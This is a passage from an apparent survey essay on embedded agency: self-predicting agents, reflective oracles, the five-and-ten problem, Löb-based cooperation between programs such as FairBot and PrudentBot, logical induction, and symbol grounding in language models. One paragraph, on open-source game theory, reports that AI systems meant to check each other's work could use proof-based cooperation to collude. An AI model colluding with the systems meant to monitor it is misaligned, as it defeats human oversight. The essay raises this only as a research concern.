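V(cooperate) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.8
V(defect) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.2.

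The agent cooperates, and it would do so whenever the chance that the other player is a copy of it was above 50%. An ordinary agent would give the other player a 50% chance of cooperating whether or not it cooperated itself, so it would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

The agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will do but doesn't cause the copy to cooperate, so causal decision theorists will object, as they do to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Meulemans and colleagues could have given their agent a causal rule, which would update its beliefs on percepts but not on its own actions. They chose the evidential rule partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, and partly because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions. Neither reason would persuade someone who thinks defecting is the rational choice.

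Meulemans and colleagues have a stronger argument for expecting agents to be similar than for responding to that similarity with an evidential rule. If an agent gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, as AIXI does with environments, it will favour universes in which agents resemble each other, because describing two copies of a 1,000-bit policy takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated policies of that length takes about 2,000. They prove that under this weighting, an agent's beliefs about itself are never fully independent of its beliefs about its surroundings.

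The theory also bears on Levi's claim that probabilities for one's own acts are useless. As in Jeffrey's theory, the agent must give every possible action a probability above zero. But in the version that plans without limit, the agent looks for the policy with the highest value, and an action's overall probability plays no part in the choice. The action's probability *in each universe* does matter, because it determines how far taking the action would shift the agent's beliefs about its copy. Another version plans only a few steps ahead and uses its self-prediction to estimate what it will do after that. Ramsey allowed such predictions of one's own later acts.

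Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, its predictions about itself and others will converge on the truth. But this guarantee covers only predictions about what actually happens. They note that an ordinary Bayesian agent can falsely believe that any change of policy would be disastrous, and never test that belief. A robot with such a belief about the long corridor would correctly predict that it will always take the short one. Proof-based agents face a related difficulty in the five-and-ten problem.

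### Reflective oracles and their price

The guarantee requires a set of hypotheses that includes the agent itself, and such a set is hard to construct. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and the first agent's policy is missing from the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs, which may change its best policy, so the first agent's list may need a new entry too. That changes the first agent's policy in turn, and the process may never end. Researchers call this the grain-of-truth problem, because each agent needs to give some weight to the policy the other actually follows.

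In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to stop this regress. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer alone. An ordinary oracle can answer questions about programs, but questions about programs that consult the oracle itself require a more powerful one. A *reflective* oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it. Each question has the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than q?" The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly q, in which case it may answer at random.

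This exception avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. This is the same kind of fixed point as the display that reads 60%.

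Researchers have used reflective oracles to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include environments that contain other agents of the same kind. Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to agents that are themselves part of the universe. They also propose an alternative oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions, and prove that it exists. An agent can ask this oracle only a limited number of questions per action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

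These agents need more than an ordinary computation that finishes with an answer. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are "limit computable", which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the oracle's answers. But the program can't in general tell how close its estimates are. A robot delivering a crate would have to stop the series at some point and act on an estimate that might still change. Limit computability is still an improvement on the original AIXI, which is not even limit computable unless its choices only have to be nearly optimal. Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version an excellent approach to the problem of embedded agents, but they call its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation.

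## Agents that decide by proving theorems about themselves

An agent that consults a reflective oracle receives answers without working them out. Standard models of belief similarly credit an agent with every logical consequence of what it believes, an idealisation called logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces this problem to a 1962 book by the logician Jaakko Hintikka.

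A logically omniscient robot that knows the corridor figures therefore already knows that the short corridor scores −14 and has nothing left to calculate. Hájek's reply to Levi depended on an agent that knows it will choose the best option but has not yet worked out which one that is, and such an agent cannot exist in a model with logical omniscience.

Probability theory makes the same assumption. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement logically implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Probability theory requires an agent to be at least as confident in a statement's implications as in the statement itself. A perfect Bayesian agent would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

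Some logics, such as the one in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), do not require an agent's explicit knowledge to include everything that follows from it. In that paper, an agent must also be aware of a statement to know it explicitly. An agent can therefore miss a consequence, but a model of reasoning also has to describe how an agent finds one. A proof-based agent searches for proofs about what follows from each of its actions. Its axioms may imply a result from the start, but the agent cannot use that result until the search finds a proof.

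### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that faces this choice. It has its own source code and that of its small world, which simply pays the agent the value of the bill it takes. The program works as follows:

1. Search for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* are each 0, 5 or 10.
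2. If the search finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

If the program searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though the obvious sentence to prove has *x* = 5 and *y* = 10, which would lead it to take the $10.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let □P stand for "the system contains a proof of P". Then:

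If the system proves □P → P, it also proves P.

Löb's theorem shows that a system can prove □P → P, which means "if the system proves P, then P is true", only when it can also prove P itself. Even a trustworthy system therefore cannot prove □P → P for every P.

Now let S be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". The failure follows in five steps:

1. Suppose the system contains a proof of S. Given enough time, the program finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, so it takes 5.
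2. The world then pays 5, which makes the first half of S true.
3. The program does not take 10. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. The system can work through steps 1 to 3 itself, because it has the source code of both programs. It therefore proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S. The program finds a proof of this kind and takes 5.

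Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical error, and S is true of this agent. The problem is that the "if" in S is what logicians call material implication. "If I take 10, I get 0" means only that the agent does not both take the 10 and get something other than 0. This is true of any agent that takes the 5, and so are "if I take 10, I get 10" and "if I take 10, I get a million dollars".

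The system can prove the first two of these sentences without contradicting itself. Together they imply only that the agent will not take the $10. Once a system proves that an agent will not take an action, it can prove any claim about what follows from that action. An agent that deduces everything about its own behavior therefore has no usable information about its alternatives. Jeffrey's evidential formula fails similarly, because an agent certain that it will not take the $10 has to divide by zero to evaluate taking it.

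A longer proof search does not correct the mistake, because it is what allows the agent to find the spurious proof. Experience does not correct it either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees the payoff.

### Changing the proof search

One repair is to look for short proofs first and act on the first one that compares the two bills. This works in the simple version of the problem because the proof that each bill pays its own value is very short. But if the program that runs the world pays the same amounts only after a long calculation, a genuine proof has to follow that calculation while a spurious proof can bypass it, so the shortest proof may be spurious. A time limit has the same weakness, because a limit that allows enough time for genuine proofs about a complicated world may also allow enough for spurious ones.

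Another repair makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. Online discussions call this "playing chicken with the universe". In the five-and-ten problem, S and the fact that taking the $10 bill yields $10 together prove that the agent will not take that bill. An agent with this rule would then take it, making the conclusion false. A sound system proves only true statements, so it cannot prove S about this agent, provided the agent searches far enough to apply the rule.

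The rule depends heavily on the system being sound. If a robot has one false axiom about itself, it might prove that it will never drive off the loading dock, and the rule would then make it drive off.

A critic in one online discussion argues that the rule fails even without false axioms. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and its brain scans prove that it will picture 5. Taking the 10 would mean picturing 10, which contradicts the scans, and any payoff for taking the 10 follows from that contradiction. The critic says the rule never applies because the agent has proved something about its imagination, not its choice. But these facts give a very short proof that the agent will not take the 10, so an agent that searched a little further would apply the rule after all. The critic also objects that the rule prevents one contradiction without explaining what it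 means to suppose a different choice, which is harder to answer.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent whose search order gives it similar protection. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for an action it can prove leads to each one, and takes the first such action it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with getting $10. If it found a proof that taking the $5 led to getting $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so a sound system contains no such proof. The system does contain a proof that taking the $10 leads to getting $10, so the agent takes the $10.

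Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that this works more generally when the agent evaluates its own actions. If the system proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action led to the best outcome. The agent would then have to take either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that it had proved led to the best outcome.

The procedure loses this protection when it evaluates a different program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. The system proves that this program will never output Medium, and therefore that outputting Medium would yield 3. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent, since it is unclear what it would mean for the rock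 to choose High.

The procedure also needs an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists. If outcomes depend on chance, there may be no proof that any action leads to a particular outcome. Perfect prediction can also be a disadvantage. In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human playing against the agent who knows that it is a powerful predictor can write 9. The agent proves that the human will write 9, so it writes 1.

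### Uncertainty and experiments

No agent can be certain that its hardware will work perfectly, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this small uncertainty is enough to keep the agent's alternatives open. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find a spurious proof about the cases within that 95%.

Uncertainty can also lead the agent to imagine the wrong alternative. Suppose the corridor robot always takes the short corridor unless a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. When it considers taking the long corridor, it must assume that it is damaged, so the long corridor will look dangerous no matter how quick it is.

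Another solution is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This gives it evidence about actions it would otherwise never take, and Demski and Garrabrant think it solves many cases. It fails when the result depends on whether other people can predict the action. In their example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer would reject an applicant who had a settled policy of stealing, but could not foresee a single random theft. Random experiments would not reveal that the policy fails, because a random theft might be profitable.

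### Supposing something impossible

An intervention on a causal graph avoids spurious proofs because it sets the action directly instead of deriving it from the agent's source code. Soares and Fallenstein object that this requires a graph in which the action is a single node, whereas a detailed description of the agent would contain many transistors. For example, a difficult calculation might overheat the agent. The extra heat would result from how the agent chooses, and a graph without the transistors may omit it.

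The intervention also changes only the agent's own action in a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, even though the two programs cannot give different outputs. Soares and Fallenstein therefore consider a "logical graph", in which both actions depend on one node for the shared algorithm.

Such a graph needs a way to identify the same algorithm written in different programming languages. It also has to represent an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time, and programs that resemble the agent without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general rule for how changing one program's output in the graph should affect the others.

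One online proposal instead has the agent consider the payoff that would result if a simple program that always outputs 10 took its place. Facts about such a program are easy to prove, so the agent doesn't need spurious proofs about itself. A commenter replied that this is essentially a causal intervention. This substitution solves the five-and-ten problem but may fail when other agents respond to the program itself.

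These repairs are all attempts to give a sensible meaning to a supposition that contradicts the agent's source code. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. People seem able to reason about some counterpossibles. For example, experts can describe how internet encryption would fail if P = NP (roughly, if any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). Their reasoning would still seem sensible if someone proved that P ≠ NP. But in standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so no conclusion about a counterpossible is better supported than any other.

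A theory of counterpossibles would have to specify which laws of logic to suspend and what remains true without them. Soares and Fallenstein leave open whether a satisfactory theory exists. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the right answer looks obvious to someone outside the problem because they have already separated the agent from the rest of the world. Listing the options in a decision table makes this separation, but a proof-based agent starts from a description of the world in which its own program is just another part.

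### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose the players in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

An early solution was a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains. But two CliqueBots defect if their code differs at all, even in ways that don't affect behaviour.

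*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

It is less clear what two FairBots will do, because each is waiting for a proof about the other. If each tried to find out by running the other's program, neither would finish. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and B mean "the second cooperates". The argument, first found by Slepnev, is short:

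1. From their source code, the system proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would also provide proofs of A and B separately. The system therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B". Both programs find a proof of cooperation, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate because of the same kind of self-fulfilling proof that costs the five-and-ten agent $5, and each receives a payoff of 2 instead of 1. The two programs can be written in different programming languages, because the argument depends only on how they act on the proofs they find.

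FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although FairBot would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

| Payoff to | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
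|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to check the second condition in a system stronger than Peano Arithmetic. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove.

The online proposal for the five-and-ten problem also goes wrong against PrudentBot. An agent that followed it would work out how PrudentBot would treat a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. PrudentBot defects against both, so the first program would get 0 and the second 1. The agent would therefore defect and get 1, while a FairBot in its place would get 2.

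No program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. Barasz and colleagues also say their results don't show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. The programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even versions with limited searches might take impractically long to run. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept.

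### Programs with limited proofs

Real programs can search only for proofs up to a maximum length, *k*. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that such programs can still cooperate. The proof constructs a sentence that means "if this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". Because the sentence refers to itself, it avoids an endless chain in which one program proves that the other proves that the first proves something. Two copies of DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot with limited proof length, cooperate if *k* is large enough.

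In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of *k*. DupocBot defects by default, whereas CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In the paper's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two must take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

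Proving that a search failed can take more work than the search itself. A program might look for a proof, of length at most *k*, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. A sound system can't contain such a proof, because finding it would make the program cooperate. So the search fails and the program defects. A proof of length *k* therefore can't always show that a search of this size has failed. If it could, it could also show that this program defects, and the search would have found it.

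This matters when one agent's action depends on another agent's failure to find a proof. Duclaux and colleagues describe an opponent that cooperates with DupocBot only because the opponent's proof search fails. DupocBot would cooperate in return if it could prove this within its limit, but whether it can depends on an open problem about the length of consistency proofs. A proof-based agent may therefore be unable to use a relevant fact about another agent, even though it follows from the proof-based agent's axioms.

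Programs may also have only partial information about each other. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. In experiments with eight programs, giving them more information about each other generally increased cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues consider this a possible danger, because AI systems meant to check each other's work could use the same mechanism to collude.

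### Logical induction

An agent that relies on proof has no opinion about a statement until its proof search ends. But mathematicians can be fairly confident in an unproved conjecture, and the corridor robot might guess that a long calculation will favour the short corridor because similar calculations have. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a way for a program to assign probabilities to logical statements and improve them as it computes.

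"Logical Induction" treats the probability that a program assigns to each statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process proves theorems in the background, and imaginary traders buy and sell shares at the program's prices. The program is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

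Suppose a program keeps pricing the claim "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents as *n* grows. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share for each of 1,000 digits receives $500 and eventually pays out about $100. A trader could repeat this indefinitely, so a logical inductor's prices for these claims must move towards 10 cents, assuming no efficient method predicts the digits better. It reaches this estimate without calculating the digits.

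A logical inductor can also learn how statements are related before it can prove any of them. For example, if a calculation has only one output, "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" cannot both be true. Well before it can finish such calculations, the inductor can learn to give these pairs of statements probabilities that add up to no more than about 100%. Its probabilities become fully consistent with logic only in the limit, as its computing time grows without bound.

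Logical induction gives an agent a limited way to trust its own reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge become inconsistent if agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. These logics assume that whatever an agent knows is true (□P → P for every P), and by Löb's theorem every P is then provable, including false ones. A logical inductor does not make this assumption, but according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), it still comes to place strong trust in its own reasoning.

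Logical induction describes how a reasoner can grow more confident in a claim before proving it, which neither a decision table nor a proof search represents. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Its guarantees apply in the long run, with little indication of how long an agent must wait for them. It also doesn't choose actions or select which questions to work on.

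Giving up logical omniscience does not solve the five-and-ten problem either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent with limited reasoning may still work out what it is going to do. If it becomes almost certain that it will take the $5, it needs a probability for what would happen if it took the $10, but it may have almost no evidence to base it on.

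## Whether a formal system can give its own symbols meaning

A proof-based agent can prove that taking the $10 bill yields 10 even if none of the symbols in its proof stands for money. Similarly, a doctor could use the numbers in the corridor table to choose between two medicines, one that cures 80% of patients in 10 days and the rest in 30, and another that cures everyone in 15. The options would again score −14 and −15, and the arithmetic would not show whether the table was about corridors or medicines.

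Some critics conclude that a formal model cannot have beliefs or goals of its own. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Beliefs and goals are about things, such as corridors and crates.
2. A formal system only relates symbols to other symbols.
3. Relations between symbols cannot by themselves make any symbol be about something.
4. So a formal model of an agent has no beliefs or goals of its own, and its symbols mean only what people take them to mean.

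### The Chinese Room and the symbol grounding problem

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of this argument in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person finds the matching shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The answers look like those of a native speaker, but the person understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this person does, so running a program is not enough for understanding. In his terms, syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) is not sufficient for semantics (what the symbols mean).

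Critics replied that the whole system of person, rulebook and room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still understand no Chinese. Other critics suggested putting the room inside a robot with cameras and wheels. Searle answered that the person would just receive more symbols, without knowing that some came from a camera.

Searle's objection directly influenced the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. As *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) explains it, the problem is how the interpretation of a formal system's symbols can be intrinsic to the system instead of depending on people outside it. Harnad compared such a system to a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who knew no Chinese could look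 up word after word without learning what any of them meant.

Harnad proposed to ground some symbols directly in perception. A system would first learn to sort what its senses detect into categories, such as horses and striped things, and name them. It could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" before it had seen a zebra.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes this idea precise. Its "reachable set" contains every word someone could learn through definitions alone, starting from a vocabulary they already know. To find this set, a program adds each word whose definition uses only known words, then repeats this with the larger vocabulary until it can add no more.

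### Liu's formal version

In *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Liu (2025) treats grounding as data compression and on that basis tries to prove that symbol systems have limits of this kind. Liu has also given a logical version of the argument, which separates a symbol's sense from its reference. Axioms can give a symbol sense by fixing its role inside the system, but reference requires a connection to something outside.

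The logical version describes a system by its symbols, their definitions and a grounding set, which contains the symbols already connected to something outside the system. A symbol is groundable if its chain of definitions reaches at least one member of the grounding set. A small dictionary for the corridor robot shows that this condition is weaker than the one for a reachable set. In this example, only "crate" and "station" are grounded, and grammatical words such as "at" and "not" are ignored.

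| Word | Definition | Groundable in Liu's sense | In the reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivery | crate at station | Yes | Yes |
| late delivery | delivery with delay | Yes | No, because "delay" has no known meaning |
| blocked | not clear | No | No |
| clear | not blocked | No | No |

Liu makes four claims about such systems:

1. A closed system, whose grounding set is empty, cannot ground any symbol.
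2. A system with a finite, fixed grounding set cannot define "groundable" consistently and completely for all truths.
3. A system cannot infer a new grounding from its own rules. It needs an update from outside, which Liu identifies with physical transduction, the conversion of a physical signal such as light into an internal one.
4. No fixed algorithm for judging what symbols mean can replace this update.

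### Where the proofs fail

The claim that nothing in a closed system is groundable follows directly from the definition, since no chain of definitions can reach a member of an empty set. This does not make such a system inconsistent. The system might prove the sentence "this sentence is not groundable" without also proving its negation. A conflict arises only if we add the premise that a system should not prove meaningless sentences, but formal systems routinely prove sentences whose symbols no one has interpreted.

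Even calling the sentence true requires a further premise. *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (Lajevardi and Salehi, 2023) shows that, without extra premises, it is fallacious to infer that a sentence is true because it attributes a property to itself and has that property. Lajevardi and Salehi found an argument of this form in the informal introduction to Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness, though his technical results do not depend on it.

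The proof about finitely grounded systems also uses the sentence "this sentence is not groundable". If one of its words leads to a grounded symbol, the sentence is groundable, so it is meaningful and false. "This sentence is written in French" is also meaningful and false. A system can prove that both sentences are false and remain consistent.

Gödel's argument about his sentence, roughly "this sentence is not provable", relies on the fact that a sound system proves only true sentences. If the sentence were false, it would be provable, and a sound system would have proved a falsehood. A groundable sentence, however, can be false. For example, "The short corridor is always blocked" can be groundable in a warehouse where the corridor is usually clear.

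The latest version of Liu's argument links grounding to proof by modelling a "computationalist" hypothesis that equates grounding with derivation inside the system. "Not groundable" then means "not provable", so Gödel's theorem applies. Any consistent system with enough arithmetic, and axioms that a program can list, leaves some truths unproved. But this result is about proof rather than meaning. Someone can understand a sentence that no system proves, including a false one, so people who think minds are computers have no reason to accept that a sentence gets its meaning from being derivable.

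The claim about inferred grounding relies on a supposed contradiction between what a system proves before an update and what is true afterwards. Suppose that at 9:00 the robot has a symbol, S17, that isn't connected to anything, and it proves that S17 is not groundable from its current grounding set. At 10:00 its camera software links S17 to forklifts. S17 is now groundable from the new set, but the theorem is still true of the old one. The two statements are about different sets, so they don't contradict each other.

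A simpler argument supports part of Liu's conclusion. Even if the robot could prove at 9:00 that S17 would refer to forklifts an hour later, the proof would not itself connect S17 to forklifts or enable the robot to detect a forklift.

The claim about algorithmic judgment does not account for the new input a fixed program can receive. An engineer could give a robot a program that groups similar camera images and creates a symbol for each new group. The program would never change, but its grounding set would grow whenever the robot encountered a new kind of object. After any number of updates, the robot would still be unable to prove some truths of arithmetic, but this would not stop its symbol for forklifts from referring to forklifts.

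Liu also draws on Turing's idea of an oracle, which can answer questions that no algorithm can, but a sensor need not have that power. The robot's program lacks only one bit of information, whether the short corridor is blocked, and the sensor supplies it.

Liu's compression version starts from the correct observation that almost all possible strings of data are random, so no program can shorten them much. Fewer than 1 in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by 10 bits or more. Liu represents possible "worlds" as strings and concludes that a purely symbolic system can ground almost none of them.

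However, a random string would remain incompressible even if the system had a camera or were replaced with a person. Reference does not depend on compression. People can talk about the results of yesterday's 1,000 coin tosses even though the list has no shorter description. The robot's surroundings are also much more regular than a random string. If blockages are independent and happen on 20% of trips, a record of 1,000 trips takes about 722 bits on average instead of 1,000.

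### What this means for models of systems with sensors

The proofs fail, but it is still plausible that definitions alone do not connect symbols to the world. The table that fits both corridors and medicines illustrates this without any theorem about self-reference. The objection therefore shows that a decision model has no beliefs or goals of its own.

Even if a formal model can't give its own symbols meaning, it can still represent an agent whose internal states have meaning, just as a map can represent a corridor without containing one. In the model, the word "blocked" at the top of a column gets its meaning from the analyst who wrote it. The harder question is whether some state inside the robot would still be about blockages if no analyst had labelled it.

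When boxes fall into the corridor, the robot's sensor changes a stored bit, and that change makes the robot go the other way. Renaming the bit in the program would alter neither effect. The objection's second premise is therefore true of the table but false of the robot, because the robot's symbols are also connected to boxes and wheels.

Searle would reply that the sensor only delivers more symbols. But human nerves also deliver only electrical and chemical signals, so his reply depends on some other difference between brains and robots. He thought the difference was that brains have causal powers that running a program does not reproduce.

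A causal connection does not fully determine what the bit means. Suppose shadows occasionally trigger the sensor. The bit might mean "blocked", in which case the robot sometimes makes mistakes, or "blocked or in shadow", in which case it never does. The engineers would say "blocked", because they installed the sensor to detect blockages. A critic could argue that the standard for a correct reading comes from the engineers, just as the robot's goal does. A defender could look for the standard in how the robot learned. If training strengthened the connection between the bit and the wheels only because it helped the robot avoid blockages, that is a reason to count the sensor's responses to shadows as errors.

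How symbols relate to each other can be further evidence of what they mean. In an example from *syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, an observer thinks that an agent's symbol "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and that "snark" means fur. If "snark" almost always occurs when "gavagai" does, "gavagai" probably means a rabbit. If it almost never does, a meal is more likely. This pattern is evidence only because the agent's symbols, unlike a table of invented numbers, developed through interaction with the world.

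Harnad's own standard requires far more than a working sensor. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. A system passes T2 if its use of language is indistinguishable from a normal person's. To pass T3, it must also be indistinguishable from a person in how it senses and acts on the world, and its use of language must be grounded in those abilities. He holds that grounding requires T3 capacity, and he stresses movement as well as sensing. The corridor robot falls far short of T3, although its bit distinguishes a blocked corridor from a clear one. Harnad's standard may be right for the full meaning of human words, but it seems too high for the limited belief a decision model would attribute to this robot.

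### Grounding in language models

A language model trained only on text has had no direct contact with the things its words describe. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form lacks the necessary connection between that form and what speakers use it to communicate. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that fluency alone does not settle whether a model refers to anything, even when the model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

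Language models process vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than the discrete symbols used in older AI programs. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière therefore call the modern version of the symbol grounding problem the "vector grounding problem". They distinguish several kinds of grounding that people often treat as one, including reference to things, links to perception and action, and relations between representations. A model could have a rich system of relations between words without referring to things or having links to perception and action.

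*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes three replies. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice, a prime number or a quark directly, and a model can learn from text how these concepts relate to others. This is plausible for "prime number", but relations alone could not distinguish the corridor table from the medicine table. A network of thousands of concepts is much harder to reinterpret than a table with two rows, so accidental matches are less likely, but this doesn't explain what connects the network to one subject rather than another.

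Another reply is that speakers can inherit a word's reference from their community. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because the name's history of use leads back to astronomers who have. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference similarly, since they train on what such communities have written. This would connect the models' words to things outside the text, which the appeal to relations among symbols does not do.

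Using a name that others use may not be enough to refer to what it names. A parrot that had learned to say "Andromeda" would probably not be referring to a galaxy. On one common view, a speaker inherits a name's reference only by intending to use the name as others do. If so, language models can inherit reference only if they have intentions, and the evidence that they do is still thin. Reference can fail even among people, and *What General Intelligence Requires* notes that courts have rules of evidence and standards for expert testimony partly because of such failures. If a warehouse swapped the names of its two corridors, a model trained on the old documents would give wrong directions until someone corrected it.

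In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad accepts that language can pass on meaning indirectly and considers this the source of its power, but he argues that grounding cannot be "indirect all the way down". Supporters of inherited reference could agree, because on their view the chain ends with people who have seen galaxies and rabbits. They disagree with Harnad about whether those people must be part of the system that uses the words. They clearly do not have to be when someone who has never seen Andromeda uses its name, although such a person has learned many other words through direct experience.

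In the remaining reply, Ellie Pavlick argues that researchers should examine models' internal representations instead of relying on thought experiments. The maps that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found are evidence of this sort. List reports that their data covered places around the world, in the United States and in New York City, as well as historical figures and news headlines. Different kinds of thing, such as cities and landmarks, shared the same representation of space.

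A map inside a model is still a set of relations, and it would fit another planet with the same layout just as well. If the map is about anything, it is about Earth, because people on Earth wrote the text that shaped it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* combines these points about structure and cause. It presents evidence that vectors learned from different kinds of data share a common semantic structure, and suggests that the right patterns of co-occurrence could ground a model's outputs if they were "caused in the right way". The paper offers this as a possibility to take seriously rather than a detailed solution.

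Not everyone thinks such connections are enough. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. He treats the dispute over language models as the latest form of a three-decade philosophical debate about how the word "cat" connects to actual cats. Language-processing researchers were also divided in a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, where about half of respondents thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

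List notes that many current systems can process images, audio and video as well as text, and that people can connect them to robots. If a language model controlled the warehouse robot, boxes falling in front of a camera could produce the message "short corridor blocked", and the model could respond by sending the robot the other way. The model's use of "blocked" would then have a present connection to blockages, as well as the one inherited from its training text.

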